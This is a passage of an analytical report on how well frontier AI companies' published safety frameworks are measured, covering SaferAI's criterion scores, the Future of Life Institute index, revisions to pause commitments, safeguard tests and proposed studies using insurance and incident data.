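*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists capability thresholds in nine of these policies and protection of model weights in eleven. Such a count can include very thin commitments. Stelling and colleagues gave both xAI and Naver 0% for the security measures that protect weights, so at least one of METR's eleven policies probably mentions the subject without explaining what the company does. xAI's framework stated only that the company had "implemented appropriate information security standards".

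In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its policy had spread to other companies. It said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies now use similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic also reported that its stricter set of safeguards, ASL-3, had proved feasible and been active for relevant models since May 2025. This is useful evidence of adoption, although Anthropic is judging its own influence. It does not show how many attacks the safeguards prevented.

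Use of NIST's framework is harder to measure because NIST does not certify users, so researchers have to ask companies. In surveys cited by Trout and colleagues, one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents, but nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. Neither figure measures use of the NIST framework or its generative AI profile. Researchers could get better evidence by asking companies for verifiable documents, such as the test plan that the profile calls for in GV-1.3-003.

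### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

In a study that first appeared in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much the published frameworks commit companies to do. They scored all twelve companies on each of 65 criteria from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues.

One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. For each judgement, they published their reasoning, the relevant quotations and a suggested improvement. The criteria fall into four groups that count equally towards the total:

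- Risk identification covers known hazards, the search for unknown ones, and models of how they could cause harm.
- Risk analysis covers how much risk a company accepts and how it turns that into thresholds.
- Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring.
- Governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
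| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
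| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that matches the best of the twelve on each criterion. Its overall score of 54% is three times the median.

Companies did best on setting out how they decide whether to release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. Nine scored 0% on looking for risks outside their existing categories, and none scored above 10%. No company scored above 10% on setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. For measures against loss of control, the median score was 6%.

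The best practices were spread across different companies. Amazon gave the most detail on security, Anthropic was the clearest about how often it tests its models, and G42 was the only company with a dedicated risk committee of managers. A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria.

### How one criterion affects the total

Criterion 2.1.1.1 measures whether a company has defined, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. A company could describe a scenario it will not tolerate, or set a limit on deaths or economic damage. Scores can be 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, where 10% means the framework barely addresses the subject and 75% means it covers the subject in substantial detail.

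Meta scored 75% because it listed catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. xAI scored 50%. It gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but nothing for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

A strict assessor might have given Meta a lower score, because a list of outcomes to prevent does not specify how likely an outcome must be before the company stops, and no company can reduce every probability to zero. Meta scored 10% on a neighbouring criterion that covers probabilities.

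Under the study's weights, criterion 2.1.1.1 makes up about 2.3% of the total. Meta's 75% on this criterion therefore adds about 1.75 percentage points to its overall score, and Google DeepMind's 10% adds about 0.25. This 1.5-point difference is larger than the gap between their overall scores, so scoring this one criterion differently could have reversed their order. The gap between Anthropic's overall score of 34% and Cohere's 8% is much too large for that.

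Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable assessors could disagree. They discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. This improves consistency but gives readers no measure of how much independent assessors would have differed.

### Why the scores are low

The simplest explanation is that companies manage risk poorly. The best evidence is that they lack commitments that require no new science. All twelve companies scored 0% on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, although a company could make that promise in one sentence. Seven scored 0% on internal audit, which banks have used for decades. In Ziosi and colleagues' terms, these gaps look like poor implementation of practices that people already agree on.

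Another explanation is that some criteria do not suit frontier models. All twelve companies also scored 0% on expressing the risk they accept as a product of severity and probability. The invented example of biological attacks produced estimates from one attack in 200 years to two a year, so a company may decline to publish such a limit because it could not tell whether it had exceeded it. Stelling and colleagues similarly suggest that the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet, whereas companies could adopt mature governance practices from other industries, which would explain why the best governance score was as high as 75%.

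That only partly explains the 39% in risk analysis. The criteria include consulting regulators or the public about how much risk is acceptable, and the best score for this was 10%. Consultation is slow and may be unwelcome, but companies already know how to do it.

Companies may also do things that their documents omit. Anthropic published research on open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but scored 0% on searching for unknown risks, because its framework did not include the practice. The study also left out Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, from December 2025, because the older policy was more comprehensive. Such omissions can make a company look worse than it is, but a company can also look better than it is if it breaks its commitments. For example, xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model.

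Other evidence can change the ranking considerably. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers companies' research and other practices, gave them 20% and 5%. Meta apparently makes more explicit commitments than its wider safety work would suggest.

Two studies could help separate these explanations. Auditors with access to company records could check whether companies that omit a commitment from their policies also lack the practice. Researchers could also apply the 65 criteria to the public risk policies of a few banks, airlines and nuclear operators. Anthropic's 34% would look reasonable if a well-run bank scored 40%, but a bank score of 85% would make the case that AI companies lag behind much stronger. The SaferAI study has no such comparison, so its percentages are better for comparing AI companies with one another than for showing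 how far they lag behind other industries.

Stelling and colleagues present the 54% as evidence that higher scores are feasible. It shows that at least one company was willing to put each of the commitments involved in writing. Whether one company could keep them all is less certain, because a firm far from the frontier may find it easier to promise a pause or an outside audit. However, 54% is not an upper limit, since it includes zeros for promises that any of the companies could make now.

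### SaferAI's interests

SaferAI scored the frameworks against criteria it had helped create, as three of the study's authors had worked on the framework by Campos and colleagues. It therefore has a reason to think those criteria are the right ones. SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and SaferAI's advice would have given it a better idea of what the assessors value.

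The study discloses the work for G42, and its published scores show how much that company affects the results. Without G42, the best possible score on governance falls from 75% to about 70%, mainly because no other company had a proper risk committee of managers, and the overall figure falls from 54% to about 52%. The conclusion that companies could learn a great deal from one another holds without G42, though G42's third place deserves some caution.

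The choice of criteria is harder to correct for. An independent group could reduce the problem by choosing its own weights before looking at any framework, then scoring the same documents without seeing SaferAI's results.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) uses wider evidence, including benchmark results, reported incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and grouped it under 37 indicators in six domains. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded.

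Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew about and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domains, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0. The table compares the results with those in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
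|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | F |

Small changes in score mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03 and crossed a grade boundary. xAI's drop of 0.52 is more substantial, but the measurement also changed. The institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, a new expert joined the panel, and xAI, for the first time, did not return the survey.

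Some indicators have little to do with how well a company manages risk, such as whether it answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but a company could oppose the ban and still have excellent safeguards.

The index supports SaferAI's results less than it seems to. For the five companies that both assessed, the index's framework grades follow the same order as SaferAI's overall scores, except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. The Future of Life Institute's experts gave those grades, but SaferAI supplied the indicators and shared its evidence. Both projects also depend on what companies disclose. The institute says it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely publish this information.

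### Frameworks that have changed

Stelling and colleagues followed two revisions made in 2025, during their study. xAI had promised that outside red teams would test its safeguards, but its new version said only that it "may" give such teams fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind removed a doubling in the speed of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or lowered its standards.

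Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on February 24, 2026, with a long explanation of the changes. In earlier versions, it committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company changed the policy mainly because catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so slowing down might only make it fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on regular risk reports and outside review of them, and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

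Losing the pause commitment would barely change Anthropic's score under SaferAI's method. The criterion on halting development makes up 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic scored 50% on it, so losing all of that credit would lower its total by about 1.6 percentage points. Better reporting and review could make up for the loss. Whether that would be fair depends on how much one values a promise to stop, and readers who consider it essential may want to look at that criterion separately.

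By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Those three companies, Anthropic and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The institute took these changes into account in its July grades, and SaferAI updated its ratings that month. The percentages in the study therefore describe the frameworks of 2025 and are a poor guide to any company's current policy.

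### Tests of models and their users

Testing the models themselves avoids some of the problems with documents. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with a new one, which checks whether a model's refusals withstand common tricks. The index measures how well a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a developer cannot get a good score by making its model refuse everything.

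In July, the research organisation FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four frontier models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's failed at low cost. Anthropic and OpenAI also had the two highest scores in the SaferAI study, as one would expect if better frameworks led to better safeguards. But with only four companies, the same two would lead in both studies by chance one time in six. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have written more detailed frameworks because they already had larger safety teams.

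NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, launched in 2024, studies complete applications through model tests, red-team attacks and trials with ordinary users. The pilot used harmless tasks in place of risky ones. In one, an application had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, much as a company's assistant must answer questions without revealing confidential information.

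ARIA's user trials come closer to measuring effects than a review of policies can, because users may misunderstand an accurate answer or ask something that no tester thought of. However, the pilot tested measurement methods and did not compare companies that followed NIST's risk framework with companies that did not. A leaked plot is also a weak substitute for a leaked medical record, because users have less reason to try hard to get the plot.

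### Early experience with the EU code

Signatories of the EU's code of practice send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, so the office is in the best position to judge conformity. Outsiders see much less, and Trout and colleagues expect that only regulators will see much of the data the AI Act generates on serious incidents.

Companies published fuller frameworks in the first half of 2026, which suggests that legal deadlines affect what they write. The timing does not show how much the code contributed, because California's SB 53 was also in force and New York and Illinois had passed their own laws. The Future of Life Institute found that some of the new frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

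SaferAI's scores do not measure compliance with the code. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble some of the code's provisions and suggest that future work could match the two. A developer could score poorly and still satisfy the AI Office, for example by giving it details that the public version omits.

Without exposing trade secrets, the AI Office could publish how many model reports it received, how many it sent back, and the most common reasons. If half of the returned reports lacked a safety margin, for instance, the people drafting a future standard would know that this requirement needed clearer wording.

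### Incidents and insurance losses

Insurance losses would be a good way to measure the standards' effect, because insurers count claims carefully and know which customers hold certificates. But most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under older policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes that never mention AI. Trout and colleagues describe this risk as largely unpriced and invisible. Insurers that cannot tell which claims involved AI cannot compare the AI losses of certified and uncertified companies.

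Incident counts are also hard to interpret. A rise in reports may mean more harm, more users or better reporting. A careful company may notice mistakes that a careless one misses, so certification could appear to increase accidents. AI changes so quickly that year-to-year differences are hard to attribute to a standard. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months.

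Other industries have overcome similar problems by sharing data. The Closed Claims Project pooled anaesthesia malpractice claims and used them to develop better practices. According to Trout and colleagues, this helped reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports without exposing the people who make them. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents and NIST to consider an anonymous reporting system. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, since few developers will voluntarily report a near miss that could damage their reputation.

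### A study that could measure effect

Suppose an insurer covers 400 companies with customer-service assistants like the shop's. It offers to pay for certification and randomly chooses 200 companies to go first, while the others wait a year. Random choice matters because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate and would probably have fewer accidents even without one.

During that year, graders who do not know which companies are certified check the same number of conversations from each company, so the study does not rely on companies to report their own mistakes. The graders count serious errors that the researchers defined in advance, such as a wrong refund of more than $100 or the release of a customer's address. The researchers also record claims, but these would probably be too few to settle the question.

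If 200 uncertified companies average two serious errors each and 200 certified ones average 1.5, the totals would be 400 and 300. If the errors were independent, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 26, so a gap of 100 would be strong evidence that the groups' error rates differ. If errors were 40 times rarer, the expected totals would be 10 and 7.5, and researchers could not tell whether the certificate was useful.

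The errors would not be fully independent, because three suppliers provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. One faulty update could cause the same mistake at dozens of companies in a week. The researchers should group companies by supplier before choosing which go first, so that a bad update affects both halves about equally. With a larger sample, they could also assign some companies to ISO/IEC 42001 and others to AIUC-1, which would show whether minimum test scores make a difference. The organisations that sell the certificates should not run the study.

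This design would not work for frontier developers, because there are only about a dozen of them and the harms of most concern are catastrophes. Researchers could instead measure intermediate outcomes that should change before the risk of catastrophe falls, such as how hard it is to defeat a model's safeguards, how long a developer takes to notice a simulated theft of weights, and what share of promised tests it finishes before release. They could then check whether developers with stronger commitments in each area do better on the matching measure, and whether a developer's results change after it revises its framework.

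Insurers of nuclear plants also had few accidents to learn from. Trout and colleagues report that the insurers were nevertheless rating nuclear risks with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, and credit this partly to the insurers' own engineers and extensive on-site inspections. Inspectors at an AI company would need similar access to its test records, security logs and unreleased models.
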